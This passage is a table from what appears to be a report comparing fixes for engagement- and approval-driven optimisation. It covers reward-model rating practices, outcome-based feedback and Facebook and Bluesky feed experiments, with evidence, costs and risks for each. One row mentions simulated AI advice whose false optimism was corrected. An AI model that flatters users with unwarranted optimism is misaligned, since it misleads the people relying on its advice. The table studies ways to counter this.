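| Ask which answer is worse | A suggestion drawn from an audit of reward models | More reading for each rater | Low if raters also see answers with missing warnings |
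| Ask after the outcome | Good results in simulated advice, where it corrected false optimism | Delay, or trust in simulated outcomes | High for rare dangers if each user counts equally |
| Demote posts that users call bad for the world | Facebook's internal experiments on objectionable posts | Fewer visits in the strong version, no measured loss in the weak one | Moderate, since users may call upsetting news bad |
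| Stop counting angry reactions | Facebook's internal data, with several changes at once | No measured loss of activity, but possible political complaints | Low for warnings, higher for justified anger |
| Turn down extreme users or toxic posts | Randomised trials on hostile and political content | From higher enjoyment on Bluesky to a slightly worse experience in the larger trial | Low if the feed limits accounts, moderate if it filters language |
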